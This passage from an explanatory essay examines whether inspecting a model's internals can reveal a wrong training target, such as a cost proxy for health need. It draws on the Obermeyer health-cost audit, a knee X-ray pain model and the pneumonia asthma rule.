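# Whether inspecting a model's internals can reveal that its training target was the wrong quantity

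## What it means for a training target to be the wrong quantity

In supervised machine learning, a model learns to predict a recorded quantity from past examples. Each example pairs inputs, such as a patient's age, diagnoses and earlier hospital visits, with a label, such as the cost of that patient's care the following year. Developers adjust the model until its predictions come close to the labels, then run it on new cases whose labels nobody knows yet.

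The people who use a model's predictions often want to know something other than the quantity it was trained to predict. A hospital looking for the patients who most need extra help has no record of need, so its developers may train the model to predict the cost of care instead, as the makers of one widely used American algorithm did. A target is wrong when it differs systematically from what the users want to know, so that even a model that learned it perfectly would mislead them, in this case by directing help to the wrong patients. Whether a target is wrong therefore depends on how the predictions are used. An insurer could use the same model, with the same weights (the numbers set by training), to plan next year's budget, and cost would be the right target.

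Interpretability researchers build tools for examining the calculations inside a trained model. Without some notation, it is hard to discuss whether those tools could reveal a wrong target, because people use the phrase "the model learned the wrong thing" for several different faults.

### What training aims at

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of algorithms that support human decisions, uses X for the inputs, Y for the label and Y* for the intended quantity, which people usually can't observe directly. The model is a function f, and f(X) is its prediction.

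Ordinary training pushes f(X) towards the average of Y among cases with the same inputs, written E[Y|X]. For a yes-or-no label, suppose a share η of the patients with a given record have Y = 1, and the model gives all of them the score p. The average squared error is η(1−p)² + (1−η)p². *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical paper on classifiers, rearranges this into η(1−η) + (p−η)². The first term doesn't depend on p, so the error is smallest when p equals η. The paper proves the same result for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) contains the version for numerical labels such as cost.

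The derivation does not involve Y*. If 30 per cent of patients with the same record go on to have high costs, the best score for them is 0.3, however ill they are. Real models only approximate this ideal, because data are finite and no model can fit every pattern. The result also applies only to the output and does not determine what a network computes internally to produce it.

### Three faults

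A learned bug is a failure to predict the label itself. For example, if a cost model's training records mark a missing age as zero, the model may treat an 80-year-old with a missing age as a newborn and predict a cost far from the one later recorded. This error is a gap between f and Y, and we can describe it without mentioning Y*. Real cases are rarely this clear. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of a widely deployed hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The system missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. These figures could reflect a learned bug, but they could also arise if the developers' labels defined sepsis differently from the evaluators'.

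When the training target is wrong, the model f matches its label Y, but Y differs from the intended quantity Y*. For example, the British Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department's label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that this label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. A model that predicted the label perfectly would therefore also flag people who made mistakes because they have trouble with forms.

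An ambiguous target is one where Y and Y* agree on all the training data but differ elsewhere. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a software agent earns a reward for reaching a coin (the reward serves as the label). In the training levels of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned identical rewards. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Training on levels with the coin in varied places made this failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could handle coins anywhere in the level after training with the coin scattered over only the rightmost 20 per cent.

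This kind of ambiguity is common outside games. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that fixes a network's starting weights. The copies did about equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe how they would act in use. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural mismatch between training and use, which should give every copy the same defect. By that reasoning, a wrong target should also give every copy the same defect, while an ambiguous one may not. This test is rough at best, because training can favour the same easy interpretation of an ambiguous target every time, and running to the wall does seem to have been easier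 to learn than looking for the coin.

### Why held-out accuracy exposes one fault and not another

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, a random part of the records that they kept out of training. The check compares f(X) with Y on those records. In squared-error terms, the average result splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The term with Y − E[Y|X] is scatter that no model could predict from X. The term with E[Y|X] − f(X) is the model's distance from the best available prediction of the label, and a learned bug makes it larger. A wrong target adds nothing to either term. The error it causes is the gap between E[Y|X] and E[Y*|X]. The formula doesn't include that gap, so more test data would make the estimate of error against Y more precise without revealing that Y is the wrong target.

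The check can also miss learned bugs if the held-out records lack the inputs that trigger them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A random held-out sample contains the same ink, so the network passes the check but goes wrong on patients whose lesions no doctor has marked. The check misses an ambiguous target for a similar reason, because the coin is also at the end of the held-out levels. In both cases, a tester could in principle find the fault by collecting new inputs and labelling them in the usual way. This does not help when the target is wrong, because the new labels would repeat the error.

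Guerdan and colleagues split model-building into two steps: a measurement step that lets the label Y stand for the intended quantity Y*, and a prediction step that fits f to Y. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because nobody has recorded Y*. A thought experiment called the Oracle Test helps to separate the two steps. If a model predicted Y with perfect accuracy, the worries that remained would be mostly about the target.

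In practice, developers hold predictive performance to a stricter standard than the choice of label. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they chose their labels. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance. One required an AU-ROC of at least 0.7. AU-ROC measures how well scores rank cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The same people were flexible about whether the label captured what they meant, and tolerated flaws when a better label would have cost too much or complicated the system. Because predictive performance is measured against the chosen label, a model can meet the cut-off even if that label is the wrong quantity.

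### Where wrong targets come from

Often the label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quantity that is hard to measure, and it also measures something else. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat every label Y as a measurement consisting of a true value Y* plus an error. If the error averages to zero among cases with the same X, then E[Y|X] equals E[Y*|X], and a model with enough data learns the intended quantity despite noisy labels.

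Systematic error, unlike random error, does not average out. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the difference with height. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler vary, but their average approaches a person's true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average report is too high. A model trained on those reports would learn the exaggeration along with the height. Health costs have the same defect as a measure of illness, because they also depend on how easily patients can get care. Two equally ill patients will have different costs if one of them cannot get to a doctor.

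Developers may choose such targets out of convenience rather than carelessness. Liu and colleagues argue that cost labels follow naturally from how institutions produce data, since hospitals keep many of their records to bill insurers. Past human decisions are another convenient label. Coston recalls the admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School, which was trained on earlier admissions decisions and so learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Testing the algorithm against those same decisions would have scored this screening as accurate.

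A training target can also be wrong because past decisions changed the recorded outcomes, a problem called decision dependency. Someone deciding which patients to treat usually wants E[Y(0)|X], the expected outcome without treatment for a patient with features X. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y|X], the expected outcome under the treatment decisions doctors actually made.

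A group's recorded death rate can differ greatly from its risk without treatment. In an invented example, 60 in 100 frail patients and 20 in 100 sturdier patients would die without treatment. Doctors treat nine in ten of the frail patients, chosen without regard to their chances, and none of the sturdier ones. Treatment cuts a frail patient's risk to 10 in 100. The records then show a death rate of 15 per cent among the frail (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10) and 20 per cent among the sturdier, so a model that accurately predicts recorded deaths ranks the frail group as safer. A hospital that rationed treatment by the model's scores would withdraw it from the frail patients it was keeping alive. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes this pattern for patients who received more intensive care. The best-known instance is a pneumonia model that rated people with asthma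 as low-risk.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, studied the problem in child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate and an investigation can change what happens to the child. They note that a model of E[Y|X] will understate the risk for cases that responded well to intervention. They also show that the usual evaluation, which scores predictions against recorded outcomes, is misleading here. It makes a correct model of E[Y(0)|X] look bad because the model predicts harm in the cases where intervention prevented it.

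Their remedy is to train on untreated cases only. This recovers E[Y(0)|X] if every kind of case had some chance of going untreated and X includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The data cannot confirm the second assumption. Still, Zhang and Coston single out decision dependency because, when these assumptions hold, it has a concrete repair that proxy error lacks. Liu and colleagues find that models of plain E[Y|X] remain more common in practice.

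The two problems can occur together. In Guerdan and colleagues' framework, a decision may affect Y and Y* in opposite directions. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise their costs (Y) while improving their health (Y*). A developer who corrected for the effect of enrolment on cost would still have a model that predicts cost rather than health.

A wrong target lacks what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as separate from predictive accuracy and as something to argue for with several kinds of evidence. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to predictive models and turns it into questions for developers about whether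 a prediction task is legitimate and its data suitable.

### What an inspector can look at

A glass-box model, such as a sum of one curve per input, is one whose full calculation a person can read without special tools. An inspector can look up how predicted risk changes with age, or how many points a diagnosis adds or subtracts.

Most large models cannot be read in this way, so inspectors rely on indirect methods. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a particular prediction. It might show, for example, that past spending did more than any diagnosis to put a patient at the top of the list. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if developers removed or reweighted one training example. Inspectors can use these estimates to find the training examples that a prediction depends on most.

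Other tools work on a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations to test whether they carry particular information, such as a patient's sex. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

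These methods use the model, its inputs and sometimes its training labels. None of them takes Y* as an input, so an inspector who concludes that Y was the wrong quantity must get some knowledge of Y* from elsewhere. The question is whether an inspector with these tools can discover that a model's target was wrong and tell that fault from a learned bug. People disagree about how much knowledge of Y* this takes, and whether looking inside the model adds anything to that knowledge.

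One view is that inspecting a model cannot reveal a wrong training target, because the fault lies in how the label relates to the world and can be found only by comparing the label with other measures of the intended quantity. Defenders of readable models reply that experts know enough about the world to recognize that something is wrong with the data when a curve shows a dangerous illness as protective. A third group thinks inspection works when people can tell the features a model should use from those it shouldn't, and fails when they can't.

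## The view that the fault lies outside the model: the health-cost audit

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives the plainest statement of the view that only measuring the world can reveal a wrong target. This guide for organizations that use health algorithms calls the intended quantity an algorithm's ideal target and the label its actual target. It warns that no routine check will reveal that the two differ, so someone has to state the ideal target and test the algorithm against it.

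The guide contrasts this fault with cases where the target is right but the algorithm predicts it badly. A pulse oximeter measures how much light passes through a patient's skin, and an algorithm converts the reading into an estimate of blood oxygen. Doctors do want to know blood oxygen, but the estimates were worse for Black patients, probably because the developers had trained the algorithm mainly on White patients. A developer can find this kind of learned bug with ordinary checks, such as counting the patients from each group in the training data and comparing the errors for each group.

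Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, an essay on regulation that Obermeyer co-wrote, gives a procedure for making this distinction. For each group, the auditor compares the algorithm's scores with the variable it predicts, and then with the ideal target. If the scores track the predicted variable equally well in every group but track the ideal target unevenly, that suggests the target was wrong. Neither comparison requires access to the model's internals. The essay presents this as an advantage, since companies can keep their trade secrets and regulators don't have to understand every way a model can go wrong.

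This view has two forms that are easily confused. The modest form holds that an auditor doesn't need to look inside a model, and the ambitious form holds that looking inside couldn't help. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute falls somewhere between them. In its example, a physician wants to predict the diagnosis a patient would receive if everyone had timely and accurate tests, but the labels record diagnoses made under the access patients actually had. The article objects that people sometimes mistake such cases for transparency problems, though it accepts that more transparency can reveal that the bias is present. The best-known outcome audit, of an algorithm that ranked patients by predicted health costs, is strong evidence for the modest claim. Outcome audits don't test the ambitious claim, because it depends on what a model's weights can contain.

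### How the programme chose patients

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. They are expensive, so hospitals use the algorithm's scores to ration places. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

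At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave primary-care doctors information from the patients' records and prompted them to consider enrolment. Ideally a hospital would enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, but identifying them is a causal question. Health systems avoid this question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, so they only have to predict need.

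The sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured and all in primary care at some point between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm's inputs came from one year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the next year.

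### Comparing the scores with costs and with health

Against its own label, the algorithm did well. Obermeyer and colleagues tested its calibration across race, meaning whether patients with the same score R went on to have the same average outcome in both groups. For costs C the condition is

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

and it roughly held at every level of risk. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Whatever learned bugs the model may have had, they did not make it badly misjudge the costs of either group.

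The same test gave a different result for health, which the researchers measured by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in hospital records. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so counting diagnoses can understate how sick they are. Laboratory results and vital signs are less affected by this, and they showed the same disparity. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg systolic), more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

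Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, by an average of $1,801 a year. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was still $1,144. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same cost, and so to receive the same score.

The types of spending also differed. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Since everyone in the sample had insurance, the researchers considered explanations other than lack of coverage, such as transport, inflexible jobs, childcare and distrust between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended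 preventive care.

Selection rates alone would have hidden this. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample (counting each year of each patient's records separately) but 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold, so an auditor who compared only these percentages might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. Their share above the threshold was higher because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for other patients, but it was still too low for how sick they were.

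To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated a selection with no gap in health. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures the size of the disparity. A model with a better label would not necessarily select the same group, because the swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.

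Decision dependency could also have biased the audit. If the programme had greatly improved the health of the people it enrolled, high scorers would have looked healthier because their scores had led to their enrolment. The researchers ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before they used later health to judge the scores.

### Changing only the label

These comparisons suggest that the cost label is at fault, but they don't show how a different label would have changed the results. The researchers therefore trained three models of their own on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models again excluded race as an input and differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

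The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk. The middle columns give those patients' percentage share of all costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in the test data.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
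| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others, and the largest difference in any of the middle columns is 4.4 percentage points. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the total-cost model and the chronic-conditions model. The standard errors on those shares are 0.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A developer who compared the three labels on general predictive performance would have seen little reason to worry about which one to use, although the choice of label largely decided who received help.

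The experiment shows how much the choice of label matters, but not which label is right. Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. They also consider avoidable cost a useful label, since the programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. Someone who preferred avoidable cost to chronic conditions as the label would pick a noticeably different group of patients, and the table contains no evidence that this choice would be wrong.

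Human review did little to correct the algorithm. The patients the hospital enrolled, 1.3 per cent of the sample, were 19.2 per cent Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band, at the same rates, would have produced a group that was 18.3 per cent Black, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

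The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. Some improvement was predictable, because the disparity was measured in health and the new label included health. Even so, it is hard to blame the original disparity on how the maker fitted the model, because the same procedure produced much less of it with another label.

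The researchers conclude that this kind of bias can be fixed without new statistical techniques, such as ones that remove correlations between predictions and race. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give another reason to be wary of purely formal fixes, arguing that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalized groups and can leave every group worse off.

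### What the auditors needed to know

Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective function (the quantity that training optimizes, here accuracy at predicting cost), and to records of what patients later cost and how ill they were. They did not base their findings on the model's weights. For the label experiment, they trained their own models on the hospital's data, whereas the algorithm's maker had trained the original on a national dataset.

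They write that without access to an algorithm's training data, objective function and prediction method, outsiders can only guess at why a disparity arises. The Brookings essay calls for much less, only the algorithm's scores and data on the outcome that matters. The two positions are compatible, because finding a disparity takes less information than explaining it.

Without knowing the training label, the auditors would still have found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because that comparison uses only scores, race and health records. They could not have told whether the developers had chosen the wrong target, or had chosen health and predicted it poorly for Black patients, as the oximeters measured blood oxygen poorly. They might have suspected cost after comparing the scores with other recorded quantities, because the scores tracked cost equally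 well in both groups. But they could not have been sure, because other measures of how much care people use might have fitted about as well.

Suppose the auditors had known the label but had no health records. They would have had good reason to distrust a cost label, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients at the same level of need. But sicker people do generally cost more, and nobody could have worked out from these facts alone whether the resulting disparity was trivial or enormous.

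So the outcome data revealed the harm and its size, and knowing the objective showed that the cause was a wrong target. The objective is often much easier to obtain than the outcome data. In the playbook's worked example, a team leader calls the algorithm a "risk engine" and is confused when asked which variable it predicts. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional materials that it predicts next year's costs. Scores linked to detailed health records are rarer, and the 2019 team described its dataset as a rare opportunity.

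The researchers had health records, which gave them a more direct way to find the fault, and they did not try to find it by inspecting the model. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how an inspector without those records would have fared, and it does not show that the weights would have been useless.

### Knee X-rays and patients' own reports of pain

Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the health-cost audit, later tried a different label in radiology with three other researchers. The 2022 paper *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out the resulting algorithm as one built to remedy a disparity.

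Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is decades old and based on studies of white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, from stress for example, or the grades miss something inside it. A network trained on the radiologists' grades could not show which, because it would also miss whatever they miss. The team therefore trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray.

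They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others. In the test group, the average pain scores of Black and non-Black patients differed by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the difference to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 per cent of it. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43 per cent. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a physical source that is visible on an X-ray but not reflected in the standard grade.

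Reported pain depends on mood, stress and much else, which may make it look like a worse label than an expert's grade, but influences that don't show in an X-ray mostly average out in training. The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, against 10 per cent for the grades. A more serious worry is that a network could infer race or income from the image and use that to predict pain. The predictions remained informative after the team controlled for race, income and education, and the network predicted pain better than the grades did within each of those groups.

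This tests label choice less cleanly than the three cost and health models do, because the team compared its network with the radiologists' grades rather than with an identical network trained only on those grades. As a check on their methods, they did train a network to predict the grades, and it reproduced them closely, so it would probably have had the same omissions. The pain network also learned to predict the grades and 18 other radiographic features as secondary targets. The choice of patients also mattered. When the team removed Black patients from the training data, the network reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size.

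The team also tried to find out what the network was using to make its predictions. They masked small regions of an X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The resulting heatmap centred on the joint, which suggested that the network was not relying on stray marks in the image. The radiologists' grades and the other known features together explained 73 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, but the team could not say which features of the knee explained the rest. Although patients' reports had revealed that the grades omitted something, the team could not identify it with their tools for looking inside the network.

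In a simulation, replacing the grades with the network's measure of severity raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11 to 22 per cent. The team calls this analysis speculative because it could not observe how surgeons make the decision.

### Disputes and changes in practice

The health-cost study did not name the algorithm. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, made by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. On 25 October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told the company either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum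 algorithm for racial bias* reports that the company thanked the researchers for their "validation".

The company's answer was accurate, and the study had reported the same thing. The disagreement was about what the scores were for. The company added that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, but this concerns other parts of the software and does not affect the finding about the cost score.

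Cost was a normal choice of label in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this type, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer said that cost is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning, and that he hoped developers would run basic audits before a product reached patients. Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. That December, two senators wrote to five insurers and two federal agencies to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*.

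Obermeyer and colleagues report in their playbook that they have since replicated the study in other settings and worked with dozens of organizations. In their experience, wrong targets are far more common than failures to predict the right one. They give no count, and organizations that seek out experts on label choice may not be typical, so this is better evidence that the problem recurs than of how often. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe choosing the wrong target as distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

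Some guidance for developers now covers the choice of prediction target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering it still requires someone who has a view of what patients need and some data to test the target against.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) looks for a warning sign in the data before anyone deploys a model. It proposes a metric called AEquity, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients with high predicted total costs, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47. Among patients with many predicted chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison could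 help a developer choose the better label, provided the developer has already recorded chronic conditions and thought of predicting them. In lower-risk patients, though, all the differences between races were significant, so a gap in the metric doesn't by itself identify a wrong label.

An audit that checks a model's predictions against illness may also not go far enough. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure what happens to people when an institution acts on a model's predictions. They cite Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out, which appears to have had little or no effect on the pupils' success. By that standard, a patient's number of chronic conditions is a proxy, since the hospital ultimately wants to know how much the patient would gain from the programme. The 2019 audit established that cost was a worse guide to illness than its users assumed,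 but it adopted the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients gain most.

Inspecting a model can sometimes raise a useful suspicion about its label. The 2022 checklist mentions a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with stroke, but they appear more often in the records of people who use a lot of health care. The checklist treats this as a fault in the model's design. The predictors could equally point to a problem with the label, because a stroke is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor and is diagnosed. The list of predictors is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

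Developers often give a risk model every available input, on the theory that more information helps. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make the scores worse when the model is trained on a proxy label, such as arrests in place of crimes. The paper shows that developers should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. In a simple linear model, an inspector can read the direction for the proxy from the sign of the input's weight. The direction for the true outcome has to come from data on that outcome, or from someone who knows the subject well enough to tell that the sign is wrong.

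## The view that a readable model exposes the fault: pneumonia and intensive care

In the mid-1990s, a group of American doctors and computer scientists discovered a wrong training target by reading one of their models. They wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The model included a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger to anyone with pneumonia, so they looked for an explanation and found a likely one in how hospitals had treated asthmatic patients. People who favour inspecting models often cite this episode. The best known of them is Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project and later worked on readable models at Microsoft Research.

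### The asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate of the several kinds of model the project compared. On one dataset, a network reached an AU-ROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. A program that learned if-then rules was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, including the asthma rule.

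The rule was true of the records because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the model's predictions might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

Nobody could read the neural networks, but the team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. The developers could easily have fixed that one pattern by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma input, or relabelling every asthmatic as having died. They gave up the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received especially aggressive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy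 was protective without anyone noticing. The team used logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a developer could correct it by changing one number.

### How the curves add up to a prediction

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model, a type of glass-box model that adds up one curve per input. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, and described each patient by 46 inputs from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. If p is the probability that a patient dies, the model has the form

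log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of death, a scale on which separate contributions to risk can be added. Each f is a curve learned from the data, and the constant β₀ sets the average level of risk. A second version adds terms for pairs of inputs that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. People can read each of these terms as a heat map. The researchers kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor would have to look at 56 graphs to check the whole model.

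The training procedure builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can follow both gradual changes and sudden jumps in the data. The researchers repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data and plotted how much each curve varied, so readers can see which details to distrust.

Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so values above zero raise a patient's predicted risk and values below zero lower it. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. With a baseline risk of 10 per cent, β₀ is about −2.2. If a patient's other inputs contributed nothing, the model would predict a risk of about 8 per cent at age 45 and about 14 per cent at age 86.

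The additive model was readable without being less accurate. On 4,352 held-out test patients, it had an AU-ROC of 0.854, or 0.858 with the pair terms. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two much less readable methods, random forests and boosted trees, scored 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, and all the figures measure how well the models predicted recorded deaths.

The asthma pattern was still there. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its curve has only two points, and the point for asthmatics was below zero, meaning lower predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited those terms.

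The model is easy to edit because its terms are separate. A developer can delete the asthma term, which leaves the average prediction about where it was, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the deletion as a conservative edit. It gives asthmatics the risk of an otherwise similar average patient, when their risk without special care may well be higher. The graph doesn't show how much higher, so whoever redraws it has to get that number from medical judgement or a separate estimate of untreated risk.

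In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect inputs such as asthma during training and edit the model afterwards, rather than withhold them from the start. The pneumonia data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often accompany asthma. A model trained without the asthma input could attribute some of the asthmatics' good survival to those inputs instead, where a reader would have more trouble recognizing it.

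### The same model is right for an insurer

The pneumonia model predicted its label correctly. The label, Y, was whether the patient died under the care that doctors actually gave. The hospital wanted to know Y*, whether the patient would die if sent home. For asthmatics, Y and Y* differed because doctors' past decisions had affected which patients died.

The asthma term made the model better at predicting recorded deaths, whereas a learned bug would have made it worse. The improvement held for the test patients as well as the training patients because doctors had treated asthmatics in both groups the same way. Caruana says in his slides that learning any pattern of this kind raises a model's test score. Deleting the asthma term should therefore lower the score slightly, even if it makes the model a safer guide to admission.

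Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, uses the example of an insurance company to illustrate that whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. An insurer setting prices and reserves needs to know how many patients will survive under the care they usually receive. Asthmatics will continue to receive intensive treatment, so the insurer should leave the asthma term as it is. A hospital deciding whom to admit should change it. Both would be looking at the same graph, so a reader who didn't know the model's purpose could not tell whether the graph showed a fault.

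Caruana agrees with those who say that the fault lies outside the model. He writes that the problem is in the data and that a model is neither right nor wrong in itself. He argues for readable models because people can notice the problem by reading them. This happened in the pneumonia project, where, as far as his accounts show, nobody had raised the treatment of asthmatics as a difficulty before the rule appeared.

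### Searching the curves for signs of treatment

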